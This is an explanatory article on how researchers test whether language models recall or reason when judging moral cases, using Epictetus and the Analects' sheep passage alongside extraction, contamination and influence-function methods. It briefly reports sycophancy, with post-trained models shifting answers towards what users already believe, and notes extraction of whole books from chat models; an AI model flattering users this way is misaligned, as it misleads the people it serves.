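# Testing whether language models reason or recall in ethical judgement

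## What it means for a model to recall or to reason about ethics

Large language models write by predicting how a text will continue, one word fragment at a time. They learn to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, including the best-known works of ethics and centuries of commentary on them. When someone asks a model a moral question, the answer often follows an established tradition such as Stoicism or Confucianism. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have devised tests of whether such an answer comes from memory of those works or from reasoning about the case.

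### One answer and four ways to explain it

In an invented exchange, a woman tells a model that her firm gave a colleague the promotion she wanted. She has slept badly for a month and asks whether she is right to be so upset. The model replies that the decision was never hers to make, but that she controls her work and her response to the news and should put her effort there. This is an endorsement, because the model presents a Stoic position as correct. If it had written that a Stoic would advise her to let the matter go, it would only have described the position.

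The model may have recalled the answer, meaning that it produced the answer because training stored its wording or its usual conclusion. The advice closely matches the opening of the Enchiridion, a short handbook by the Stoic teacher Epictetus, which lists "office" among the things beyond our power. A model that can reproduce that passage word for word has memorised it. But a model could also have stored just the conclusion that people who are disappointed at work should let go of what they cannot control.

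Or the model may have applied a pattern, a way of arguing that it learned from many texts and can use on new content. Here the pattern is to separate what the person can change from what she can't, and to recommend that she work on what she can change. Therapists and sports coaches often argue this way, mostly without mentioning Epictetus.

Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, would also explain the reply. If the people who rated the model's draft answers liked calm, constructive advice, the model will tend to draw on whichever tradition offers it.

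Finally, the model may have derived the answer independently, which means it worked from the considerations in the case to a position that training had not supplied. In this case, the firm has decided, distress will not reverse the decision, and lost sleep is making her work worse. Someone who had never heard of the Stoics could reach the same advice from those facts.

The reply alone does not favour any of these explanations over the others, but they predict different results when somebody changes the question or the training.

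| Explanation | The wording changes, the relevant facts do not | A morally relevant fact changes | The training data change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | The answer weakens as the question drifts from its familiar form | The old answer tends to persist, even where it no longer fits | The answer goes when the stored texts go |
| Applied pattern | The answer holds | The answer changes if the pattern has a place for that fact | The answer survives the loss of the Enchiridion, but not the loss of every text that argues this way |
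| Post-training | The tone holds, but the verdict may bend towards an opinion the user lets slip | The answer changes if post-training rewarded attention to such facts | The answer differs between the same model before and after post-training |
| Independent derivation | The answer holds | The answer changes with the facts, including facts no text discusses | The answer survives as long as general knowledge and skill in argument do |

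Suppose the promotion panel broke its own rules and the woman can appeal until Friday. A model that repeats a stored conclusion would still tell her to let go. A model that applies the pattern would now count the decision among the things she can influence, and so would a model that derives its answer. This change therefore does not distinguish applying the pattern from deriving the answer.

That requires a case where the pattern misleads. Suppose she *won* the promotion by spreading a false rumour about her colleague, and now cannot sleep. She cannot change the past, so the bare pattern leads to advice to be calm, but most of what matters in the case counts against calm. Even this case can only detect reliance on a fairly crude pattern. A model using a pattern detailed enough to account for guilt and amends would pass, and the more detailed the pattern, the closer its predictions come to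 those of derivation.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for reasoning in general. It uses "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of a text the model has seen, and "comprehension" for learned association that survives a paraphrase. It defines reasoning as a search. Starting from an input x, the system passes through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and stops at the first state that satisfies some test H(x, s). This is a search because both the choice of the next step and when to stop depend on what the earlier steps found.

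What they call memorization is narrower than recall as defined above, because a model can still retrieve a stored conclusion after a paraphrase that would prevent it from retrieving a stored sentence. Their account also fits mathematics better than ethics, because a mathematical search has a recognisable end, while people disagree about what would satisfy H in a moral case.

The same guide also discusses contamination, which is the presence of a test's items, or of discussion about them, in the training data. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can treat it as routine. So contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of something weaker, even if the exact item is new. Famous moral dilemmas are highly vulnerable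 to this because philosophers have published variants of them for decades.

### Where ethical text enters training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus.

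A model lowers that average by storing a passage that appears thousands of times in the same words, which is how verbatim memorisation comes about. When an argument appears in thousands of different wordings, storing any one of them helps little, and the model does better by learning the argument's structure. Two works of ethics, the Enchiridion and the Analects (the collected sayings of Confucius), appear both verbatim and in paraphrase.

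Outsiders can't check which texts most models were trained on, but the developers of OLMo-2-32B publish its training data. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched that data for phrases matching 26,382 of the model's English answers to moral questions. Of the documents they retrieved, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from an intermediate stage and 2.8% from post-training. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the answers overlapped word for word with the matched text, and the overlap was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

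That is evidence against wholesale copying as the normal source of moral answers, but much weaker evidence against stored conclusions, which need not share any wording with their source. The shares also don't measure influence. Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not show that a document caused an answer, and there is so much more pretraining text that it would dominate any such count.

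Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on sample answers first. Then they have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model picks up moral content from both the samples and the preferences, often without anybody having decided on an ethical doctrine. One side effect is sycophancy, in which models trained to please evaluators shift their answers towards what the user already believes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* covers this in its background section.

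Some developers also train models on written moral principles. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's public texts, calls this "moral compression", meaning that developers reduce disputes between many moral vocabularies to a short list of principles or trait labels. A company can then rank examples and count behaviours against that list. A Stoic or Confucian idea could reach the model this way under a label like "honest" or "respectful", with no sign of where it came from.

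Post-training probably does not create much of a model's ethics. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. They looked in each model's internal activity for five moral concerns that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. After pretraining alone, all seven models already separated all five concerns from social convention. The pretrained models scored between 0.16 and 0.71 on a measure of this separation. Post-training raised the score for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the scores for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. However, telling a text about loyalty from one about table manners falls short of moral reasoning.

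Evidence from judgements supports the same conclusion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used an algorithm that needed no human labels to draw moral labels from pretrained models. On Norm Bank, a benchmark of moral judgements, the results matched or beat every human-supervised baseline.

Later training can also remove moral content. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers instilled compassion for animals in a model at a middle stage of training. Training the model for helpfulness afterwards damaged its general moral reasoning in English more than training it on computer code did.

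So post-training mostly selects and weights what the model learned in pretraining. This sets it apart from the other three explanations, because it can be true alongside any of them. In the promotion case, it might explain why the model gave the Stoic answer instead of an angrier one it could equally have written, while recall or an applied pattern explains how the model could produce the Stoic answer at all.

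### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, supplied the standard terms for this difficulty in *Nature* in February 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the central distinction to UAB Reporter (2026): moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. He said that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

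*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what a speaker knows of a language from how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. We infer people's competence from their performance fairly freely. A student who answers a series of moral questions well has probably understood something, because no student has read all the published answers. The inference is weaker for a model, which may well have read them.

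Haas and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem". As Freire and colleagues report it, the problem is that it is hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether the model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) restates the problem as imitation of the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. The two versions differ slightly, because a model could reproduce a pattern with perfect stability and so have the problem in the first sense but not the second.

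Competence is partly behavioural, and observers can check that part. Libert and colleagues require a "coherent policy", meaning that verdicts stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation do, and respond when those features change. In UAB Reporter, May gives the example of lying to your spouse, which is usually wrong, but not usually when you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details in cases the model has not seen before.

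Knowing which of the four explanations is true does not always settle whether a model is competent. A model that only recalls answers performs without competence. A model that applies a learned pattern may or may not be competent, depending on whether it responds to the considerations that matter or only to features that usually accompany them. Many competent people rely on learned patterns most of the time.

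Freire and colleagues also discuss a more demanding sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current models lack it. May doubts that current systems are competent even in the less demanding sense, though he thinks future ones might be. The tests concern the less demanding sense.

### Two passages: the Enchiridion and the sheep

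Epictetus was born in the 50s CE, spent part of his life as a slave, and later ran a school in north-western Greece. His student Arrian wrote up his teaching as the *Discourses* and abridged it as the *Enchiridion*, which Thomas Wentworth Higginson's 1890 translation titles *The Handbook*. Epictetus begins it by dividing everything into what is within our power ("opinion, aim, desire, aversion") and what is beyond it ("body, property, reputation, office"). He says that people who treat the second group as their own will suffer and complain, but that nobody can compel or harm those who claim only the first. When something beyond our power troubles us, he says, we should be ready to call it "nothing to you".

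According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, this rests on a theory of value whose key idea is *prohairesis*, or volition, the capacity for choice that Epictetus identifies with the real self. In this theory, only the condition of one's volition is good or bad, and everything else is an "external" with no ultimate worth. People feel grief, fear and envy because they mistakenly place their happiness in externals, and these emotions fade when they correct that judgement.

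This is easily misread as advice not to care, and according to the encyclopedia article, the *Enchiridion* is in places a misleading guide to the philosophy. In the *Discourses* Epictetus insists that although externals are indifferent, "the use we make of them is not indifferent". He compares the good person to a ball player who runs hard for a ball that has no value in itself, and he thinks a parent should stay at a sick child's bedside. Under the full doctrine, the woman who has until Friday to appeal may do so, and argue her case well, provided she does not stake her happiness on the result. A model that has stored little more than the slogan will tend to miss that the doctrine allows this.

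English translations of Epictetus differ in ways that help test for recall. Elizabeth Carter's 1758 translation, *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, opens "Of things, some are in our power and others not", and George Long's 1887 version, *The Handbook*, is nearly identical. The most popular version online opens "Some things are in our control and others not". *The Enchiridion*, a George Mason University course handout, wrongly credits this wording to Carter. A model that makes the same error has almost certainly picked it up from the web, since reasoning about Stoic ethics would not lead to it.

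The second passage is Analects 13.18. The Duke of She, a regional governor, tells Confucius about a man in his country known for uprightness, who testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among the upright people where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that uprightness lies in this.

The Duke and Confucius both use the word *zhi* ("upright" or "straight"), but they disagree about what it requires. For the Duke, it means applying the law to everyone alike. Confucius ties it to *xiao*, or filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents. A disciple in the Analects (1.2) calls *xiao* the root of *ren*, or humaneness, the central Confucian virtue. On this view, people first learn to treat others well within the family, so a son who hands over his father damages the source of the conduct the Duke hopes to encourage.

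The saying is narrower than it may seem. Confucius does not approve of the theft, and elsewhere (4.18) he tells children to object gently when their parents do wrong. The verb *yin*, used for what the father and son do, can mean actively hiding something or only keeping quiet about it. The offence is also minor, and according to an old gloss the father only kept an animal that had strayed.

In this passage Confucius gives a verdict on one case and hardly any argument, and two thousand years of commentary have filled in the reasons. The Enchiridion is almost the opposite, because Epictetus states a general principle and anyone testing a model's grasp of it has to supply the cases. Some of the commentary on Confucius is hostile. Han Fei, a political thinker of the third century BCE, retold the story in defence of the state. In his version a magistrate puts the son to death for reporting his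 father, and crimes in the country then go unreported. Han Fei concludes that a ruler's honest subject can be an unruly son to his father. A model trained on both versions has two conclusions stored for the same case, so recall alone does not determine which one it will endorse.

### People learn ethics from texts too

All of this assumes that recall and reasoning are different enough to be worth separating, and one can object that in ethics they are not. Epictetus studied under the Stoic Musonius Rufus and read Zeno, Cleanthes and Chrysippus, the founders of the school, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the essentials of his thought to them. Confucius said of himself (Analects 7.1) that he transmitted and did not invent. It would be strange to say that Epictetus was only reciting, yet he did not derive his views independently if that requires that nobody gave him the position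 beforehand. By that standard, neither did Confucius or nearly anyone else who has held a considered moral view.

Work on the models themselves gives the objection some support. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers sorted the directions in a model's weights by how sharply its errors grow when the weights move along them. Removing the flatter directions impaired recitation of memorised passages, arithmetic and the recall of facts, but affected logical reasoning much less. The researchers place these abilities on a continuum from verbatim recitation to reasoning from scratch. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) takes the idea further and treats memorisation as the basis for generalisation.

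If that is right, recall and reasoning differ by degree in models, as they do in people. A model that applies a learned pattern to a new case is then in the ordinary middle of the scale, as a student of Epictetus would be when facing a case Epictetus never discussed.

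## Finding out whether a model has stored the text it echoes

Researchers can check fairly directly whether a model's weights hold a text that its answers resemble. They have mostly done this with novels, because authors are suing AI companies over copyright. The same methods work for Epictetus and Confucius, but need some adjusting for books that are old, famous and available in many translations.

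### The probability of the next fifty tokens

The older test for verbatim memorisation gives a model the start of a passage, has it continue with the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the rest of the passage comes out. In ordinary use, though, a model draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt may produce the passage on one try and something else on the next. Jamie Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how probable the passage is in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied this measure to books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

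The procedure starts with a hundred consecutive tokens from a book. The model receives the first fifty, called the prefix, and assigns some probability to the true 51st token. The researchers note that probability, add the true token to the prompt whatever the model would have chosen, note the probability of the true 52nd token, and carry on to the end. Multiplying the fifty numbers gives

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

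which is the chance that the model, given the prefix, writes exactly the next fifty tokens of the book. A single pass of the passage through the model yields all fifty probabilities, so nobody has to generate any text. It does take access to the probabilities, which is why the method suits open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

If a model has probability p of reproducing a passage on each try, its chance of doing so at least once in n tries is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. If the passage has 50 tokens and the model gives them an average probability of 0.98, p is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance of seeing the passage at least once in three tries is about 74%. If the average is 0.90, p falls to about 0.005, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 580 tries.

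The average in this calculation is geometric. If a model gives 49 tokens a probability of 1 and the remaining one a probability of 0.001, the ordinary average is still 0.98, but p is only 0.001. One odd word, such as a translator's unusual choice, can therefore make p very low for a passage that the model otherwise predicts well. The negative logarithm of p, called surprisal, is often easier to work with because the surprisals of separate tokens can be added, whereas their probabilities have to be multiplied. The two passages above have surprisals of about 1.0 and 5.3.

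Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues ran this test on fifty books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved the hundred-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The results vary widely between books. In Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, p is at least 1% across 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book and at least 50% across 43% of it. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the corresponding shares are 0.38% and 0.12%. The results also vary between models. In Llama 1 65B, an older Meta model of similar size, p is at least 1% across 25% of the *Harry Potter* book. In Pythia 12B the share is 0.4%, although that model's training data included the book.

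A model doesn't necessarily store a book that was in its training data, and most models had stored very little of most of the fifty books. But Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given only the first line of the first chapter. Commercial chat models can also reproduce whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two complete novels, almost word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

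None of the fifty books is a work of ancient ethics. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues suspected beforehand that popular books would be the most heavily stored, because other sources duplicate their text. If that is right, the Enchiridion should be well stored, since it is out of copyright and people often quote it. But its copies are split among several translations, which continue differently after the same few words.

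It is also hard to tell where a model got a passage that is widely quoted. A famous sentence in *The Great Gatsby*, about careless people who leave others to clean up their mess, has a p of 35% in Llama 1 30B and 21% in Llama 1 65B. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues caution that blogs and essays repeat the sentence, so the source may not be the novel itself. Similarly, a model may have stored the best-known lines of Epictetus from a page of inspirational quotations, without any of the doctrine that surrounds them.

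### Memory or predictability

A model can sometimes complete a passage exactly without having stored it, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, and Wikipedia passages dated before and after those data end. The model cannot have stored the later passages. With only ten tokens to produce, it completed 7.54% of the earlier passages exactly, but also about 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing alone could account for around a quarter of its exact completions of earlier passages. At fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the earlier passages and 0.04% for the later ones.

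Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, before claiming memorisation. The note criticises a study called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models had memorised up to 85–90% of some books. That study counted any run of five matching words, and it prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, which can contain the words it was looking for. Both mistakes would be easy to make when testing a model on Epictetus. A five-word match with the Enchiridion does not show memorisation, and a question that mentions "things in our power" already supplies part of the text.

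Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal test. They score N control passages that the model cannot have seen, score the suspect passage in the same way, and compute

(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

If a passage scores higher than all 99 controls, its p-value is 1/100, meaning that an unseen passage of the same kind would rank first only 1% of the time. A prompt that leaks the answer doesn't invalidate the test, because the leak raises the controls' scores too. But the controls have to match the suspect passage in source, format and length, and a poorer match makes the result less reliable.

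To test whole books, the team matched each one with a book that the same author published after the model's training data end. Text in the old book counted as stored only if it scored higher than anything in the new one. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has stored 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Most of the stored text therefore can't be extracted in practice. The test can't show whether that text can still affect an answer.

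Even new books can quote older text, which has to be removed before they can serve as controls. The book matched with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had seen many times, so the team removed those passages.

### A control for ancient authors

Epictetus is dead, so he can't write new text to serve as a control. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raise the same problem with Arthur Conan Doyle, and suggest using a looser control, such as other mystery stories, and reporting how loose it is. A closer control is possible for a translated author like Epictetus.

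A tester can compare three passages of Epictetus: the famous opening of the Enchiridion in George Long's translation, a newly commissioned translation of the same Greek, and an obscure passage from the surviving fragments, also translated by Long. The first two express the same thought in different words, so if Long's wording scores far higher, the model has probably stored the wording and isn't merely familiar with the idea. The opening and the obscure passage share an author and translator, but people quote the opening more often. If both score equally well, the model may just be good at predicting Stoic prose in Victorian English.

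A fresh translation of the obscure passage as well would complete the design. Long's versions might beat fresh ones for reasons unrelated to fame, such as his regular phrasing, and the obscure pair shows how large that advantage is. The tester would then compute

[log p(famous, Long) − log p(famous, fresh)] − [log p(obscure, Long) − log p(obscure, fresh)]

A large positive value suggests that the model is more likely to have stored a text if it is famous. The value tends to understate total storage, because Long's version of the fragments was probably in the training data too.

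Several details could spoil this test. A language model shouldn't write the fresh translations, because models tend to predict each other's prose well. A human translator will struggle not to echo earlier versions of such a well-known line. The first sentence of the Enchiridion in Carter's translation is only ten words long, which is too short to test alone, so the passage has to include the list of things that are and are not in our power.

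The sheep passage is harder still to test. In James Legge's Victorian translation, Confucius's reply is about forty words long, just over the usual minimum. But after reading that the father conceals the son's misconduct, someone who has never seen the passage can guess that the son will conceal the father's, so those words would score highly in any model. Testing the Chinese original avoids differences between translations, since nearly all copies share one wording, but the reply is only 21 characters long.

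### Recognising a book in translation

A new translation removes the stored wording, but a model may still recognise the source. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OWL* with about 3,150 passages from twenty English novels. They aligned each passage with the published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no earlier translation of the books. They then asked a range of models to name each passage's author and title and, in a separate task, to fill in a character's masked name.

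| Task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name author and title (average of models) | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| The same, with the character's name masked | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Name author and title (GPT-4o) | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| Supply the masked name (GPT-4o) | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |

On books from 2024, which the models had probably never seen, accuracy was close to zero, so lucky guesses don't explain these figures. Names clearly help the models a great deal. Word order matters much less, since shuffling all the words in a passage lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points in the new translations. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised surface patterns rather than understanding. That seems right for this task, though a well-read person could also identify the source of a jumbled paragraph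 that mentions the Mad Hatter.

Storage can be this loose even within one language. In a blog post, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab show that models which have memorised the opening of *Harry Potter* can complete it correctly even when some of the prompt is quite wrong. "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" still leads to "perfectly normal, thank you very much". By intervening on the model's internal states, the researchers found that the continuation depended more on abstract features, such as an association with characters from the series, than on the exact words of the prompt. Some of the memorised words did not depend on the prompt at all. For example, the model predicted "much" from the "thank" and "very" it had just written, which requires only ordinary knowledge of English.

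A new translation of Analects 13.18 that keeps the Duke of She, the sheep and the testifying son will almost certainly lead a large model to Confucius and his commentators. To hide the source, a tester has to rewrite the case with different details.

### Moral questionnaires that models have read

Sometimes a model has stored the test itself. Researchers often give models the standard questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral views. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) checked what 21 models had stored about four psychological questionnaires. Three cover personality, personal values and "dark" traits such as narcissism, and the fourth, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, covers the same five moral concerns that Yu and colleagues looked for inside models.

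In the January 2026 version, the researchers gave the models five tasks. A model had to write out an item given only its number, guess a masked keyword in an item, match an item to the trait or concern it measures, say how many points each response scores, and choose the response that gives a target score. Some questionnaire items are scored in reverse, which makes the scoring tasks harder than they sound.

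| Task | All four questionnaires | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Baseline for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write out the item (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.30, from a plain definition of the concern |
| Guess the masked keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25, from the lowest-scoring models |
| Match item to what it measures (accuracy score, 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20, from random choice |
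| Say what each response earns (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.94, from random choice |
| Hit a target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 2.17, from random choice |

The models showed weaker signs of having stored the Moral Foundations Questionnaire than the questionnaires on personality and values. On average, their versions of its items matched the originals less closely than a one-paragraph definition of the relevant concern would have, and they made larger scoring errors. Han and colleagues think the models had less exposure to it, since its main paper has been cited about 4,200 times, compared with 12,600 for the personality questionnaire and 7,100 for the values one.

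Some models show stronger signs of memorization than the averages do. GPT-5 correctly filled in 81% of the masked keywords in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of the requests to write out an item from the questionnaire, but its few answers were nearly word-perfect. A low extraction rate can mean only that post-training taught the model to decline.

The near-perfect matching of items to concerns is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because a model not trained on the questionnaire could do the same from the wording alone. It could tell that an item about respect for tradition belongs under authority, and that agreeing strongly will raise the authority score. Random choice is therefore too easy a baseline. A fairer one would be the model's score on newly written items in the same style, the matched comparison that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues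 ask for. The keyword task comes closer to testing memory, but its baseline comes from models that may also have been trained on the questionnaire.

The source of the knowledge hardly matters to anyone who wants to learn a model's moral views this way. A model that can identify what each item measures and produce any score it is given can present whatever moral profile its post-training favours. Han and colleagues show that models can do this when told to, but not that they do it unprompted.

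### Searching the training data

All of these tests infer what a model has stored from how it behaves. When developers publish the training data, researchers can search it directly. Infini-gram, a search tool, indexes every position in the data and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the tool can count them almost instantly, however long the phrase is. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, applies this method to a whole answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive, and displays the documents that contain them. Farid and colleagues used a search of this kind on OLMo's moral answers.

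A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it. The Stanford AI Lab researchers gave Pythia 6.9B the start of a list of medical abbreviations, and it completed the list exactly as in its training data. An Infini-gram search found that sequence there only once, so the model seemed to have memorised it from a single exposure. But a copy of the model saved before training reached that document produced the same text, because it had learned the pattern of such lists. The researchers conclude that any claim about memorisation depends on what the model would have written if it had never seen the text.

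*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested that counterfactual directly. It took 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo model could complete, replaced all the training text that contained exact copies, and trained a model on the rest. The new model still completed a significant share of the sequences. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that in similar experiments, near-copies probably stayed in the data. Near-copies are normal for Epictetus. Deleting Long's translation would leave Carter's, which opens with almost the same sentence.

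We learn even less from finding no match. A self-help article might advise readers to stop fretting over their boss's decisions and put their energy into their own work. That passes on Epictetus's conclusion, but the article may not share five consecutive words with any translation of him. A search by meaning would find the article, but also thousands of others, with no obvious point at which to stop counting them as sources.

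### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

Influence functions try to get at causes. For a given answer and a given training document, the method estimates how much the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more or less in training. One could find out exactly by removing the document and training again, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The estimate uses calculus instead:

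I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and x is the document. L(x, θ) is the model's error on the document, and its gradient ∇L shows how that error changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to the weights. Multiplying ∇L by −H⁻¹ estimates how far the document would move the weights. The function f measures the answer, usually by its log-probability, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in f.

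Suppose a model has a single weight. Raising it reduces the error on the document at a rate of 1, so ∇L is −1, and increases the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 0.5. If the curvature H is 2, the influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−1) = 0.25, which is positive, so training on the document makes the answer more likely. Real models have billions of weights, so H is far too large to compute and researchers approximate it.

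In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether models look up the answers to reasoning questions. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions each and 40 simple mathematical ones on arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. They then ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence by the surprisal of the answer.

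The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. These lower figures weren't due to answers missing from the data, since the researchers found solution steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had not ranked highly.

For mathematical questions, the influential documents mostly showed how to solve the same kind of problem. For every slope question, the larger model's hundred most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly had different influential documents. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents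 either. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from the documents and applied them to new numbers. This is an applied pattern in the sense used for the promotion case.

Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the pretraining data, so the documents that mattered might have been rare ones outside it. They think this unlikely for such elementary mathematics. They also left out post-training data. The result is best read now as an important one from 2024, obtained with small models on easy problems.

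Later work has focused on whether influence functions can be trusted. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier studies of pretraining, including that of Ruis and colleagues, did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A document may score highly because of another feature that often accompanies that property. Ruis and colleagues had run one check by retraining, which showed that removing documents ranked as influential reduced a model's accuracy more than removing documents at random. But they used fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. *Under the Influence* tests the method on pretraining by adding documents with a known property to a base set, and training one model with them and one without. This confirms that the property came from the added documents, and the experimenters can then check whether influence functions find them.

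Checks like this take a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, validating the influence estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. Different methods for tracing answers to training data also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

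### Tracing a moral answer

Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Ruis and colleagues with moral questions. The nearest work concerns animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines which linguistic features of training documents shift a model's reasoning about animals. It measures these shifts in the model's behaviour and does not trace the influence of individual documents. It also cites a 2026 study in which Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates causally influenced models' predictions. In that study, concrete language about companies' commitments had more influence in total than scorecards rating them. Researchers can therefore detect that documents affect what models write on a moral subject, but they are still far from being able to trace a model's endorsement of a view to a tradition.

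The same design could test Stoic advice. A tester would write twenty cases about different things outside a person's control, such as a lost promotion, an illness or a bad review, and rank the training documents for each answer. If copies of the Enchiridion ranked first every time, that would suggest recall. If the top documents were therapy manuals and coaching guides that argue the same way about other troubles, the better explanation would be that the model is applying a pattern.

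The result would be harder to interpret than in mathematics, though, because a page that shows how to argue like a Stoic nearly always contains the conclusion too, whereas a page that explains how to calculate a slope doesn't contain the answer to a new slope problem. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues relied on, between documents that show a method and documents that contain the answer, therefore mostly disappears. A document might also rank highly because of its consoling tone rather than its doctrine, which is the kind of confusion that *Under the Influence* describes.

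In the sheep case, Confucius's version and Han Fei's both make words like "father", "sheep" and "upright" more probable, so both might look influential whichever side the model took. A tester could avoid this by defining f as the log-probability of "the son should keep quiet" minus that of "the son should report him", instead of the log-probability of the whole answer. The ranking would then show which documents shift the model towards each verdict.

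Without an experiment of that kind, knowing what a model has stored does little to explain its answer. If it has stored both Confucius's version and Han Fei's, for instance, something else must explain why it sides with one over the other. A model that can't recite a line of Epictetus may still have learned his conclusion from many paraphrases, and repeating that conclusion would also be recall.

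## Rewording well-known moral cases

Other tests examine the model's answers instead of its training data. In a rewording test, the tester rewrites a well-known case without changing its morally relevant facts and checks whether the model gives the same verdict. A model that is recalling its verdict should be less likely to repeat it as the wording becomes less familiar.

### What changes and what stays fixed

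In the sheep case, a tester could rename the Duke of She, move the story to a modern town and replace the sheep with a bicycle. The tester could also label the options A and B, list "report him" before "keep quiet", or tell the story in the third person instead of the first. None of these changes alters the tie between father and son, the size of the theft or the official's interest in it.

Some changes of wording also change the question. "Should the son keep quiet?" and "May the son keep quiet?" can have different correct answers, because an act can be permissible without being required. Researchers often treat such questions as equivalent.

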